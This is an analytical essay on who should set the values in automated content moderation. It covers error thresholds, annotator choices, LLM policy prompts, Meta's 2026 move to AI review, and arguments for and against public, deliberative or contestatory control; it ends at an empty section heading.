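# Democratic control over the values in automated content moderation

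## How value choices enter automated moderation

Content moderation is deciding which user posts an online platform leaves alone and which it removes, hides, ranks lower or labels. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X receive far too many posts for people to read them all, so software makes most of the first decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes machine-learning classifiers as the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Human moderators now mostly handle edge cases and appeals, or label examples for training classifiers.

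*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces moderation software from keyword filters, which users could defeat by changing a letter or two, to classifiers that learn from labelled examples, and then to large language models, which can take a rule in plain English as part of their input.

Automated moderation systems make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful removal, or false positive, is action against a post that did not break the rule. A missed violation, or false negative, is a post that broke the rule and stayed up. For a given system, reducing wrongful removals usually leaves more abuse in place, so somebody has to decide how to balance the two. Companies currently make this judgement about free expression and safety, mostly in private. Proposals for democratic control would give the public a share in it.

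### One post and five choices

Suppose a Black woman posts a photograph of her friends with a caption that includes a slur many Black people have reclaimed as a term of affection. Whether the post stays up depends on choices people made long before she wrote it.

Someone has to define what an automated moderation system bans, and the written definitions differ. One test is a caption that uses a racial slur in a positive reference to a protected group. Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems on posts of this sort in *Policy Over Purpose*. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" on the basis of characteristics such as race, which on a faithful reading allows the caption. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so the caption seems to fall under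 both clauses. Companies also change their definitions over time. In two sentences near the end of *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, published in March, Meta revised its rules on violent groups and conspiracy networks so that it would now remove content about QAnon and Antifa when threat signals accompany it.

Someone also has to choose the annotators, whose judgements of example posts train or test the model. Chance and Chang used 300 posts, each judged by at least five members of the relevant community. An annotator from outside that community, who sees a caption and a slur and has a few seconds to decide, may well judge the post differently, and a classifier will learn the slur's meaning as its annotators understand it.

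Annotators often disagree, so a developer also needs a rule for merging their labels. Suppose three of five annotators read a caption as affectionate and two read it as hateful. A majority vote would label the post acceptable, while a rule requiring only two objections would label it hateful. Averaging would give a hate score of 0.4, which records the disagreement but postpones the decision. In *Precision* (2025), Meta says that when it checks its own removals, it sometimes has two people label a sample and a third break ties. This amounts to a majority vote of three, so a split decision counts the same as a unanimous one.

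The trained model gives the caption a score, perhaps 0.6, and the system acts if the score is above a threshold. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation service returns scores in categories whose definitions anyone can look up. Chance and Chang point out that the threshold is not visible in the same way.

The last choice is the penalty. The platform might remove the photograph, hide it, rank it lower, label it or disable the woman's account. The penalty affects where the threshold should be set, because she may lose her business if her account is closed by mistake, whereas a mistaken label would do her little harm. A sensible system would require a higher score for a heavier penalty.

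### The arithmetic of a threshold

The link between costs and thresholds can be stated exactly. A score p is calibrated if a fraction p of the posts that receive it break the rule, so 30% of posts with a score of 0.3 are violations. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful removal and c_FN the cost of a missed violation, and let correct decisions cost nothing.

If the system acts on a post with score p, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it leaves the post alone, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × c_FN. Acting is the better choice when

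p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold for removing a post depends only on how bad a missed violation is relative to a wrongful removal. If a missed violation is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and the system should remove some posts that are probably innocent. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

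The formula can also be used in reverse: if scores are calibrated, a threshold of t implies that a wrongful removal is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed violation. In their tests, Chance and Chang used a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma, which implies that the two errors are equally bad. They used 0.7 for Perspective API, an older service for rating toxic language, which implies that a wrongful flag is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss. They were following earlier practice and had no reason to defend a ratio, but any choice of threshold implies one, even if it is unintended. Real scores are often badly calibrated, so the ratio a platform actually applies may differ from the one the formula gives.

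A single ratio is crude because missing a threat of violence is worse than missing a rude joke. The two errors also harm different people, the author when a post is wrongly removed and the target of the abuse when a violation is missed. Setting c_FP and c_FN therefore involves judging how much each person's losses count.

A hypothetical platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 100,000 (1%) break its rules. Its engineers can offer two settings. The strict one catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9.9 million posts. The lenient one catches 60% and wrongly flags 0.2%.

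| Per day | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Right removals | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Missed violations | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 198,000 | 19,800 |

Under the strict setting, the system wrongly removes only one innocent post in fifty. But because innocent posts outnumber violations 99 to 1, more than two thirds of the removed posts broke no rule. Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops 30,000 more violations and adds 178,200 wrongful removals, or about six for each extra violation stopped. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed violation is compared with a wrongful removal, and technical facts cannot settle that. Someone who thinks a missed violation is more than about six times as bad should prefer the strict setting, and anyone else should prefer the lenient one.

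Real systems show the same pattern. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged by hand which ones broke its rules; about 27 did. Every post in the sample that Bluesky's own moderation system had flagged did break the rules, but the system had caught only 12% of the violations. Google's Gemini 3.5, given Bluesky's policy, caught 67%, but only 55% of its flags were right. Gemini therefore made about one wrongful flag for each additional violation it caught, though the sample had too few violations for a precise estimate.

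Choosing a score to rank moderation systems is a choice about values. Majumdar and colleagues compare the systems by F1, a common measure that gives equal weight to the share of flags that are right and the share of violations caught. Gemini scores 0.60 and Bluesky's system scores 0.22. But someone who considers a wrongful removal several times as bad as a missed violation would keep Bluesky's system based on the same data.

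Meta's decision to loosen its rules and enforcement in January 2025 illustrates this trade-off. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while violating content remained about as rare as before in most areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported an exception: violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Social Media Today pointed out that a company that enforces less will make fewer enforcement errors almost automatically, but will also let more harmful posts through.

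Even the error rate depends on the denominator. Meta has reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all the content people posted in a quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts its precision, the share of its actions that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of all posts and the second is a share of Meta's actions. Users post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a 0.1% error rate would mean more than 100 million wrongful removals.

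In both figures, a "mistake" is a decision that conflicts with Meta's own interpretation of its policies. A removal that correctly applies an overly broad rule therefore does not count as a mistake.

### Trained classifiers and written policies

In the older kind of system, as Palla and colleagues describe it, policy staff write a rule and turn it into guidelines, annotators apply the guidelines to example posts, and engineers train a model on the resulting labels. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its scores match the labels. The rule is then encoded in weights that nobody can read, as well as in the written document. When the company revises the document, it often finds it impractical to relabel the old examples, so the model and the written rule increasingly diverge.

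Written-policy moderation removes the middle of this process. A large language model receives the rule in plain language along with the post, and applies the rule to the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this formally. The input combines an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C, and the model returns the probability that C violates P. This probability is still a score, and someone still has to choose a threshold and a penalty.

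The rule becomes readable, and a company can change it by editing a sentence. This matters a good deal for public control, because citizens who cannot edit a classifier's weights can still argue over a written rule. The written rules may have to be long. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's.

The model's interpretation of the paragraph also carries values. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, ran a small test of this using 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had already labelled. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several forms, including versions with altered punctuation, bullet points, shortened text and padding. Bullet points produced the most accurate decisions and the padded version the least. Two of the versions, one with changed punctuation and one shortened, had almost identical average accuracy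 (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some of the same requests. An editor who changed only the punctuation would have changed whose requests were allowed, and the average accuracy would not have shown it.

What a policy leaves out also affects moderation. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and short descriptions of Bluesky's categories, the models flagged far more posts than the human judges did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate. Where the policy left gaps, the models relied on their training, which in this case favored removal.

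Models also differ in how they fill gaps. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually agreed when they had the full policy. When they disagreed over whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Human moderators split in much the same way, but a platform that replaces one model with another changes how it interprets the policy for every post at once.

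Giving a model better definitions does not always correct its misreadings. Chance and Chang compared four general-purpose language models with four systems built for moderation, and none of the eight reliably agreed with community members' judgements about reclaimed slurs. All of them did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed, the kind used in the woman's caption. Only the systems that take their policy in the prompt responded to new instructions. When the researchers supplied explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, the models changed their explanations more than their decisions. The test covered three slurs and fairly small or old models, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a public that writes a good rule will get the decisions it wanted.

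Neumann and colleagues point out that language models rank instructions, placing those of the model's developer above those of the business that uses it. The model should therefore follow a platform's moderation policy only where it is consistent with the higher-ranked instructions. A community could vote on every word of its policy and still have no say over the instructions that override it. When a decision goes wrong, Palla and colleagues note, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the wording, the model's interpretation or some combination of them. They suggest recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it, which outsiders could at least inspect.

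Policies can also consist of decided cases. Majumdar and colleagues found that showing a model well-chosen earlier decisions worked almost as well as giving it the written rules (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60 for Gemini), at about three times the cost. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system in which operators change policy by relabelling precedents, without changing the model. This might suit members of the public, who probably find it easier to say what should happen to a particular post than to write a rule.

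### Meta's move to AI review in 2026

During 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handed a large part of its human review work to language models. In 2025, WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quoted the company as saying that such models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas.

On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) explains that these vendors, such as Accenture, supply people to review posts by hand. Meta reported that in early tests the AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to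 the police. A companion page, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), says the company will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only where the AI has consistently outperformed Meta's existing systems in all its tests.

The change then happened quickly. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported in June that language models had already replaced 50% of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applied the 90% to content review as a whole. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* limits it to some types of content, as heise does, and this is the safer reading. The 50% refers to work that used to reach a person,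 and automated systems were already making many decisions before that stage.

Meta had trained the models partly on its human reviewers' past decisions, according to heise, so the system that replaced the reviewers presumably reproduces their habits of judgement. The company had been using Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. It denied that the motive was to save money. Some insiders complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that the company lacked adequate measures of their performance.

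In November more employees spoke to the Guardian. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays their account of "skeleton teams", some with two thirds or half of their former staff, and of AI that handles nuance badly, especially outside English. Users whose posts were removed by mistake found it harder than before to reach anyone who could help. bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, counted 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise is steep, but a monitoring group counts only the cases it hears about, and the figures do not separate the effects of AI decisions from those of human decisions or rule changes.

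Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more real violations, and that users can appeal. If human reviewers are wrong in 9 of every 100 removals, about the rate that Meta's precision figure for Facebook suggests, 13% fewer mistakes would mean a little under 8 in 100. That is a modest gain, though it amounts to a large number of posts at Meta's scale. The average could also improve while decisions in some languages got worse, so the employees and the company could both be right. Publishing the results by language and type of content would do much to settle the matter. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that Meta created to review its content decisions, asked for something similar soon after the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed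 the possible benefits, worried about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay", and urged Meta to share its test results across cultures and conflict zones.

If Meta's figures are right, the AI makes fewer mistakes while catching more violations, so it reduces both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. People who weigh wrongful removals and missed violations very differently could all welcome that. A more accurate model scores more posts near 0 or 1 and fewer in the middle, where the threshold determines the outcome, so the choice of threshold matters less. Greater accuracy doesn't improve the definition of the category, and a more accurate model enforces a bad definition more thoroughly.

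### Who sets the values, and how the public might

Meta openly sets the values in its moderation itself. Its expert teams, which it calls the "architects" of its AI enforcement, write the policies, train the models and check the results. It consults regulators, outside experts and the Oversight Board. The largest recent change of direction came from Meta's leadership, whose January 2025 announcements ended the company's fact-checking programme, among other things. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* interpreted the announcements as Mark Zuckerberg's concession to Donald Trump, who had threatened him with prison.

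Other people have less influence over these values. Annotators and past reviewers shape what the models learn, and a platform that rents its model from another company takes on that company's priorities. Industry bodies also have some influence. Llama Guard 3, for example, uses a list of hazards from MLCommons, whose working group drew on companies, universities and civil society. Governments set outer limits by law. Ordinary users take part mostly by reporting posts and appealing against removals.

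The public could take a larger part in three different ways. Aggregation combines many people's judgements into one decision by a fixed rule, such as a vote or an average. It suits choices that can be expressed as a number. For example, a platform could ask a large sample of users how many wrongful removals they would accept to prevent one missed violation, and take the median answer. If the median were four, the formula would give a threshold of 0.2. Aggregation is cheap and can include millions of people, but it relies on the opinions they already hold, and someone else has usually written the question.

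Deliberation is discussion in which people hear reasons and may change their minds before deciding. Defining a category seems to call for it. A group that listened to Black users explain how friends use a reclaimed word, and to people who have had the same word shouted at them, might agree on an exception that no member had considered at the start. But deliberation takes days, and only a few people can take part.

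Contestation means publicly challenging a rule or decision through a channel that must respond. It starts from a complaint, and people don't have to agree first on what the rule should be. The woman with the photograph could appeal, or a campaign group could collect fifty removals like hers and demand a change in the policy. Neumann and colleagues argue that users should be able to contest moderation decisions, and that language models should only assist human judgement because they cannot take responsibility for what they do. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recall that the group was calling for transparency in automated moderation six years earlier.

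Meta's appeals process covers only whether the company applied its rule correctly. If the woman wins her appeal, Meta restores her photograph but keeps the definition, the annotators and the threshold that led to its removal.

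## The case for public control and the case against it

Giving the public a say in a platform's rules goes further than letting users appeal, and it needs an argument because companies usually set the rules for their own premises. A restaurant, for example, isn't expected to put its dress code to a vote. Legal scholars and political philosophers have offered several reasons for treating large social media platforms differently. Most concern legitimacy, the right to make a binding decision, which a company could lack even if its decisions were good.

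### Rival readings of a rule

In July 2021 Manny Marotta, a history graduate whose Instagram account reported the news from exactly a century earlier, posted about Hitler's election as leader of the Nazi party. Instagram's software removed the post, and Instagram rejected his appeal, saying the post related to "violence or dangerous organizations". *Speech Contestation by Design* (Elkin-Koren and Perel, 2023) focuses more on the lack of public argument over the removal than on whether it was a mistake. If a court had heard the case, lawyers would have debated the post's educational value and a judge would have published reasons. Another court might have disagreed, and voters could have pressed for a change in the law.

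People in liberal democracies disagree about where free speech ends. Elkin-Koren and Perel argue that they can still live together under rules they dislike if they accept the procedure behind the rules and can keep challenging them. Legislators help by leaving some standards vague. American copyright law permits "fair use" of a work without defining it precisely, and different courts apply different tests of when two works are too similar, so several readings are in force at once. Power is also divided, and courts have to explain their decisions. When St. Paul, Minnesota, prosecuted someone for burning a cross on a Black family's lawn, the state's supreme court upheld the city's ban on hateful symbols by reading it to cover only "fighting words", which the constitution does not fully protect. The US Supreme Court accepted that reading but struck the ban down, holding that a city may not single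 out fighting words because it dislikes their message.

A company that runs a moderation model acts as legislator, judge and enforcer. At any given time, the model applies the same trade-off to every post, and outsiders cannot see what it is. YouTube's Content ID, which compares uploaded videos with copyrighted works, handled 99% of the site's copyright actions in the first half of 2021. It flagged a law professor's video in which experts explained how to judge whether two songs are too similar. Elkin-Koren and Perel consider this a fair educational use, but the system measured only how much of a song the video contained. If a system learns from its own decisions, wrongly removing one post also makes it more likely to remove similar ones.

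This comparison makes the law look somewhat better than it is. Few people whose posts disappear could afford a court case, and when courts apply different tests, nobody can be sure in advance what is allowed. Companies also imposed a single rulebook on everyone when human moderators did the work. Written-policy moderation removes some of the secrecy because people can read the rule, but the same company still holds all three roles. A model's explanation also can't replace a judge's reasons. Chance and Chang found that clearer definitions changed models' explanations about reclaimed slurs more than their decisions.

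The argument also gives little support to a public vote on thresholds. If a country voted for a threshold of 0.2, the platform would still apply one trade-off everywhere. Elkin-Koren and Perel want the disagreement to continue after the rule is made. Ordinary court procedure could not handle the volume of posts, so they propose building the opposing side into the software.

### Control over what people see

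Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* begins with the condition that no political, social or economic elite should control how public opinion forms. He expects most theories of democracy to accept this condition. People who value democracy for its open discussion have reason to agree, and so do those who value it mainly as a check on the rich and powerful.

His next premise is that a few companies have such control, because they decide what most people are likely to see. Facebook and Google accounted for about 70% of news websites' outside traffic in 2017. In 2016, Facebook began ranking posts by friends and family above those by publishers, and news outlets became much less visible. This evidence is old, and Aytac concedes that journalists still follow their own principles in many cases. But if an editor picks stories partly by guessing what Facebook's software will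 promote, Facebook has some power over the news even without contacting the editor.

Aytac then argues that no way of ranking posts is neutral. Promoting whatever people already like gives a fair picture of current opinion but makes it harder for a minority to change people's minds, while giving unpopular views extra exposure helps the minority but distorts the picture. Both policies express a defensible idea of political equality, so choosing between them is a political act. The objection to corporate control therefore doesn't depend on finding bias. Some researchers found that Twitter's personalised ranking favoured right-wing parties, while in some experiments YouTube's recommendations moderated partisan bias. On Aytac's view, neither company should have had the power to decide. He is writing about ranking and recommendation, so his argument applies most directly to posts that a platform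 ranks lower, but removing a post affects its visibility even more.

Aytac argues that companies should not hold this power, but he also rejects several alternatives. Breaking up the companies would split the large networks that make platforms useful for public debate. Government control would give governments power over the channels through which citizens criticise them. Elections for representatives of users and workers would tend to favour the candidates with the most money and organisation. He concludes that randomly selected citizens should govern the algorithms from inside the companies.

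The case against a break-up seems the weakest of these. A law could require platforms to exchange posts, much as telephone companies exchange calls, so that many small companies could serve one large network. This would resolve the original complaint that a single company controls what most people see, although Aytac could still object that companies were making the decisions.

### Trade-offs that better engineering cannot remove

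Wong (2020), in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, draws on a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants in the United States will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both statements were true, and researchers have since proved that a system cannot meet both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, except in unrealistic cases such as perfect prediction.

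The same arithmetic applies to moderation. For one group of users, let b be the share of posts that break a rule, r the share of those violations that the system catches, and q its precision, the share of its removals that are correct. Correct removals are then br of the group's posts. All removals come to br/q, so wrongful removals are br/q − br, which equals br(1 − q)/q. Dividing by the share of posts that are innocent, 1 − b, gives the chance that the system removes an innocent post:

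b/(1 − b) × r(1 − q)/q.

Suppose a platform catches 80% of violations by supporters of each of two football clubs, and 80% of its removals are correct for each club. If 10% of posts by the first club's supporters break the rules and 30% of posts by the second's do, the platform will wrongly remove 2.2% of innocent posts from the first group and 8.6% from the second. By these two measures, the platform is equally accurate for both clubs, but a supporter of the second club who follows the rules is almost four times as likely to have a post wrongly removed. To equalise that risk, the platform would have to catch a much smaller share of the second club's violations or let the share of correct removals differ between the clubs.

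Wong concludes that choosing a measure of fairness means choosing whose interests to favour, which is a political question. The people who choose the measure owe a justification to those who bear its risks, since philosophers have long held that it is wrong, other things equal, to impose serious risks on people without their consent. Wong proposes to meet this obligation through public deliberation, using a framework that ethicists developed for rationing health care.

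Even if engineers cannot settle a question of values, it doesn't follow that the public should. Newspaper editors make contested value judgements every day, and readers who dislike them can buy another paper. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue for public control on grounds of equality, because developers who decide for other people without listening to them fail to treat them as equals. They conclude that a group should govern a system democratically to the extent that the system shapes what the group's members do. They avoid resting the case on better results, since that would give a stronger claim to anyone who could get still better results without the public.

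As partial support, Wielinga and Buijsman cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019) with an algorithm that divided goods among the members of a group. Participants did not think the algorithm was fairer after learning how it worked. They did think so when they could discuss the division and change it, even though 80% of the groups left it unchanged. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that participants may have thought it fairer because they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already chosen well. The study is also evidence about perceived legitimacy, which is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and that belief can be false.

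### Himmelreich's objections to more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that the demand is poorly justified because there is no gap in legitimacy for participation to fill. A critic could apply this argument to moderation by pointing out that a state can imprison people, whereas a platform can only remove their posts or close their accounts. Himmelreich also considers new forms of participation redundant because institutions already govern AI, and he expects the burden of participation to cause injustice. A retired lawyer can spare a weekend for a consultation more easily than a night-shift worker can. He also expects a participating public to overlook some moral problems and create others.

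Himmelreich's last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Lin, in *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, explains that Himmelreich is thinking of democracy mainly as competitive elections or the fair counting of preferences. Both procedures give people formal equality but don't restrict what people decide, so a majority can use them to entrench an injustice. Lin agrees that this is a danger but points out that the argument leaves out deliberation among randomly selected citizens.

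Himmelreich proposes improving the democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that carry out collective decisions, rather than leaving everything to companies. For platforms, this might mean a regulator that is more accountable to the public, instead of a citizens' panel at Meta. *Power to the People?* (2022), which is broadly sympathetic to participation, makes the related point that democratic institutions and laws are better at settling some values and norms, especially where coercive enforcement is involved.

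The redundancy objection seems weak for content moderation. Legislatures have banned threats and child abuse material, but much of what platforms remove, such as rudeness and nudity, is lawful in many countries, and companies alone decide whether to allow it. Aytac responds similarly to the worry that randomly selected citizens are not accountable to voters. Aytac argues that these citizens would take power from companies, which are also unaccountable to voters, and not from elected bodies.

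*The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, recommends comparing the cost of participation with the cost of repairing a harmful or illegitimate system, and spending more where the risk is greater. This is sensible, but it doesn't help the night-shift worker unless someone pays her to attend. The paper also responds to the complaint that ordinary people lack expertise by proposing that residents decide on objectives and acceptable risks, while experts work out the technical settings. For a platform, citizens could weigh the two kinds of error against each other, and engineers could calculate the threshold. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people learn about an issue and then make recommendations, have handled problems of similar complexity.

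In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments as plausible but mistaken, while granting that democratization may have real drawbacks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which democratic institutions to trust. Himmelreich would strengthen the existing ones, which is most attractive where those institutions work well.

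### Majorities and minorities

A constitution protects free expression largely for people whom the majority would like to silence. If the majority can vote on what those people may say, the protection is worthless when they need it. This objection to public control is especially strong for automated moderation, because software can enforce the majority's wishes across millions of posts in an afternoon. It would also apply to a vote with full turnout and no manipulation.

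Minorities have reason to fear both overly strict and overly lenient rules, however. Elkin-Koren and Perel describe an American debate in which one side regards hate speech as a means of oppressing minorities and "freedom of speech" as cover for it. The other side warns that a government allowed to suppress a view that almost everyone condemns will go on to suppress others. A Black woman who uses a reclaimed slur among friends could lose her post because a majority voted for a blanket ban, or suffer abuse because a majority that had never experienced it voted for a lenient rule.

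In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) describe the second danger in general terms. Everyone has an interest in freedom from harassment, but a majority may fail to recognise a threat to it that only a marginalised group experiences. What most people choose can therefore differ from the public interest. Cohen and Suzor add that giving extra weight to strong feelings in a voting system does not restrain a majority that feels strongly about keeping a minority down.

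Even a vote on a threshold, which seems to single nobody out, can be unfair in this way. If the second football club has few supporters, most voters will never face the 8.6% risk of wrongful removal, and they may readily choose a strict setting that raises it.

Defenders of public control usually reply that some rights should be protected from any vote, as they are under a constitution. Aytac, for example, would let constitutional courts overturn decisions that discriminate against protected groups or restrict speech unacceptably. This protects against the crudest form of majority rule, but it leaves the hardest cases to judges, who also disagree about them. Company control is no safer for minorities in principle, since a company can ignore a small group of users and no bill of rights prevents it from doing so. The risk to minorities is a stronger argument against letting a majority make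 the final decision than against giving the public a say.

### A platform's own right to speak

Some people deny that the public has any right to overrule a platform. A newspaper chooses which letters to print, and a law that put this choice to a vote would violate the freedom of the press. A platform likewise expresses a view about what is worth reading when it removes insults or promotes certain posts. Its users may have joined because they share this view. A forum for religious believers would lose its purpose if a random sample of the population could rewrite its rules.

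One of the main arguments for public control also strengthens the objection that a company has a right to its own values. If every moderation threshold embodies a value judgement, then setting one looks a lot like editing. Supporters of public control can't easily argue that moderation is full of value judgements and then treat it as purely technical when a company claims that right.

Supporters of public control can reply that the largest platforms are harder to replace. A believer who dislikes a religious forum's rules can join another forum, but a politician who loses access to Facebook cannot find the same audience elsewhere. Aytac limits his proposal to the largest platforms and search engines for roughly this reason. He also answers the related objection that a company exists only to make money for its shareholders. On one established theory of corporate law, corporations owe their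 existence to government authorisation, so the public may attach conditions. This theory supports limits on how a company does business, but it less clearly supports taking over what the company says, because the same reasoning would apply to newspapers, which are also corporations.

The objection doesn't apply to a company that voluntarily gives the public a say. But the company can end that arrangement whenever it likes, and if lawmakers require one, courts will have to decide how far a platform's rights extend.

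### When the government is the danger

Public control of speech could turn into government control. Aytac compares politicians who regulate online visibility to a defendant who picks the jury. Politicians want to be re-elected and depend on donors, so they have reasons to favour rules that help them. Even in a healthy democracy, a company, government or organised group could capture a public process and use it for its own ends.

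Daniel Kreiss and Lorcan Neill, who study media and politics at the University of North Carolina, focus on countries where capture has happened or is under way. In the interview *Why Social Media Platforms Should Adopt a 'Militant Democracy' Framework* (Hendrix, 2026), Kreiss says that proposals for state regulation of platforms usually assume a stable democracy. He says new state powers over platforms amount to "giving the car keys to the drunk" when a leader is turning the state against the press and civil society. He and Neill want platforms to adopt their own rules to defend democracy. They borrow the idea of "militant democracy" from Karl Loewenstein and other scholars of the 1930s, who argued that democracies should restrict movements that use democratic freedoms to win power and then abolish those freedoms.

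Their warning counts heavily against Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions, at least in the countries they have in mind. But their remedy relies on companies to resist a government that can hurt them. Platformer interpreted Meta's changes of January 2025 as a concession to Trump, and Hendrix himself raises the problem of platform owners whose interests have fused with those of autocratic leaders. Militant democracy also requires someone to decide which movements are enemies of democracy. Some of those movements win elections, so a company that restricted them would be overruling many of the citizens it claimed to protect.

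Random selection gives some protection against partisan control, because a party can't campaign for seats that a lottery fills. But creating Aytac's citizen boards would require legislation, and a hostile legislature could abolish them or change how they work. His proposal is therefore safest in countries that already restrain their governments.

### Letting each person choose a filter

Perhaps nobody needs to make moderation decisions for every user. Under proposals for "middleware", which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama has championed, independent services would filter or rank posts and each user would pick one. Bluesky has a version of this, in which outside groups run labelling services and a user who subscribes to one can hide the posts it labels, see a warning first or ignore the label. Because users could choose stricter or more lenient thresholds for themselves, a majority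 could not impose its taste on a minority, and neither the government nor the company would need to pick a single trade-off.

Aytac objects that individual choice would fragment public debate. Citizens need a shared space where they encounter the same issues and can organise, and a market in personal algorithms might leave them with less of it. He is fairly cautious about this, and platforms already personalise what people see, so it is hard to say how much worse middleware would be. He also distinguishes what people choose for themselves from what they would support as policy. Somebody who enjoys an addictive feed might vote against such feeds for everyone, just as many smokers favour restrictions on smoking.

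A more serious difficulty is that a filter protects only the person who uses it. If a stranger publishes a woman's home address and urges others to visit her, hiding the post on her own screen does not make her safer, because the danger comes from the people who can still see it. The same is true of intimate pictures shared without consent. Filters also affect authors. If most users adopted the same filter, its operator would decide who gets an audience, and nobody would have elected that operator either.

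Individual choice works best where the harm falls mainly on the reader, as with swearing, gore or spoilers. In those cases it seems better than any vote, because people with different tastes can all have what they want. A collective rule is still necessary where a post harms someone other than its reader. Bluesky runs its own moderation service alongside the optional ones, so even there a company still makes some choices for everybody.

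### Participation without power

A company could accept the case for public control, hold a consultation and change nothing. Cohen and Suzor argue that this is likely when the company decides whom to invite, what to ask and which answers to accept. They cite interviews in which AI practitioners described public involvement as quick consultation on narrow questions, with little say over what problem to solve. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) finds a similar pattern in American public agencies that use AI, where officials have become very good at documenting what communities tell them without letting it limit their power. Deliberation can also produce misleading results, because a group under pressure to reach consensus may report an agreement that its less confident members never shared.

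Cohen and Suzor want contestation as well as participation. People who object to a decision need to be able to organise, since most appeals procedures handle one complaint at a time and do little for a group with a common grievance. Power has to be divided so that someone other than the original decision-maker can respond. Critics also need information from sources that the company does not control. Twitter's outside Trust and Safety Council and Reddit's volunteer moderators could object only as long as the company let them. Twitter dissolved the council after a change of ownership, and Reddit removed moderators who had closed their forums in protest at a new pricing policy.

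Cohen and Suzor's example of effective pressure is Australia's "robodebt", an unlawful government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients. After people complained to the department, a whistle-blower went to the press, claimants brought class actions, and the ombudsman, several Senate committees and finally a Royal Commission investigated. Critics who got nowhere with one institution could try another, but users of a social media platform rarely have so many options.

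Contestation favours people who are already organised, and companies tend to listen most to groups that bring in revenue. On two well-known platforms for online participation, Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, a researcher found well-connected citizens exploiting the rules to increase their influence. Cohen and Suzor reply that people will coordinate whether or not the rules provide for it, and that hidden coordination is worse because nobody can scrutinise it. Their argument is persuasive on that point, but an open contest can still be unequal, and groups without money or staff would need help to take part. Contestation also can't replace a decision procedure, because someone has to set the threshold before anyone can challenge it.

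### Which public should decide

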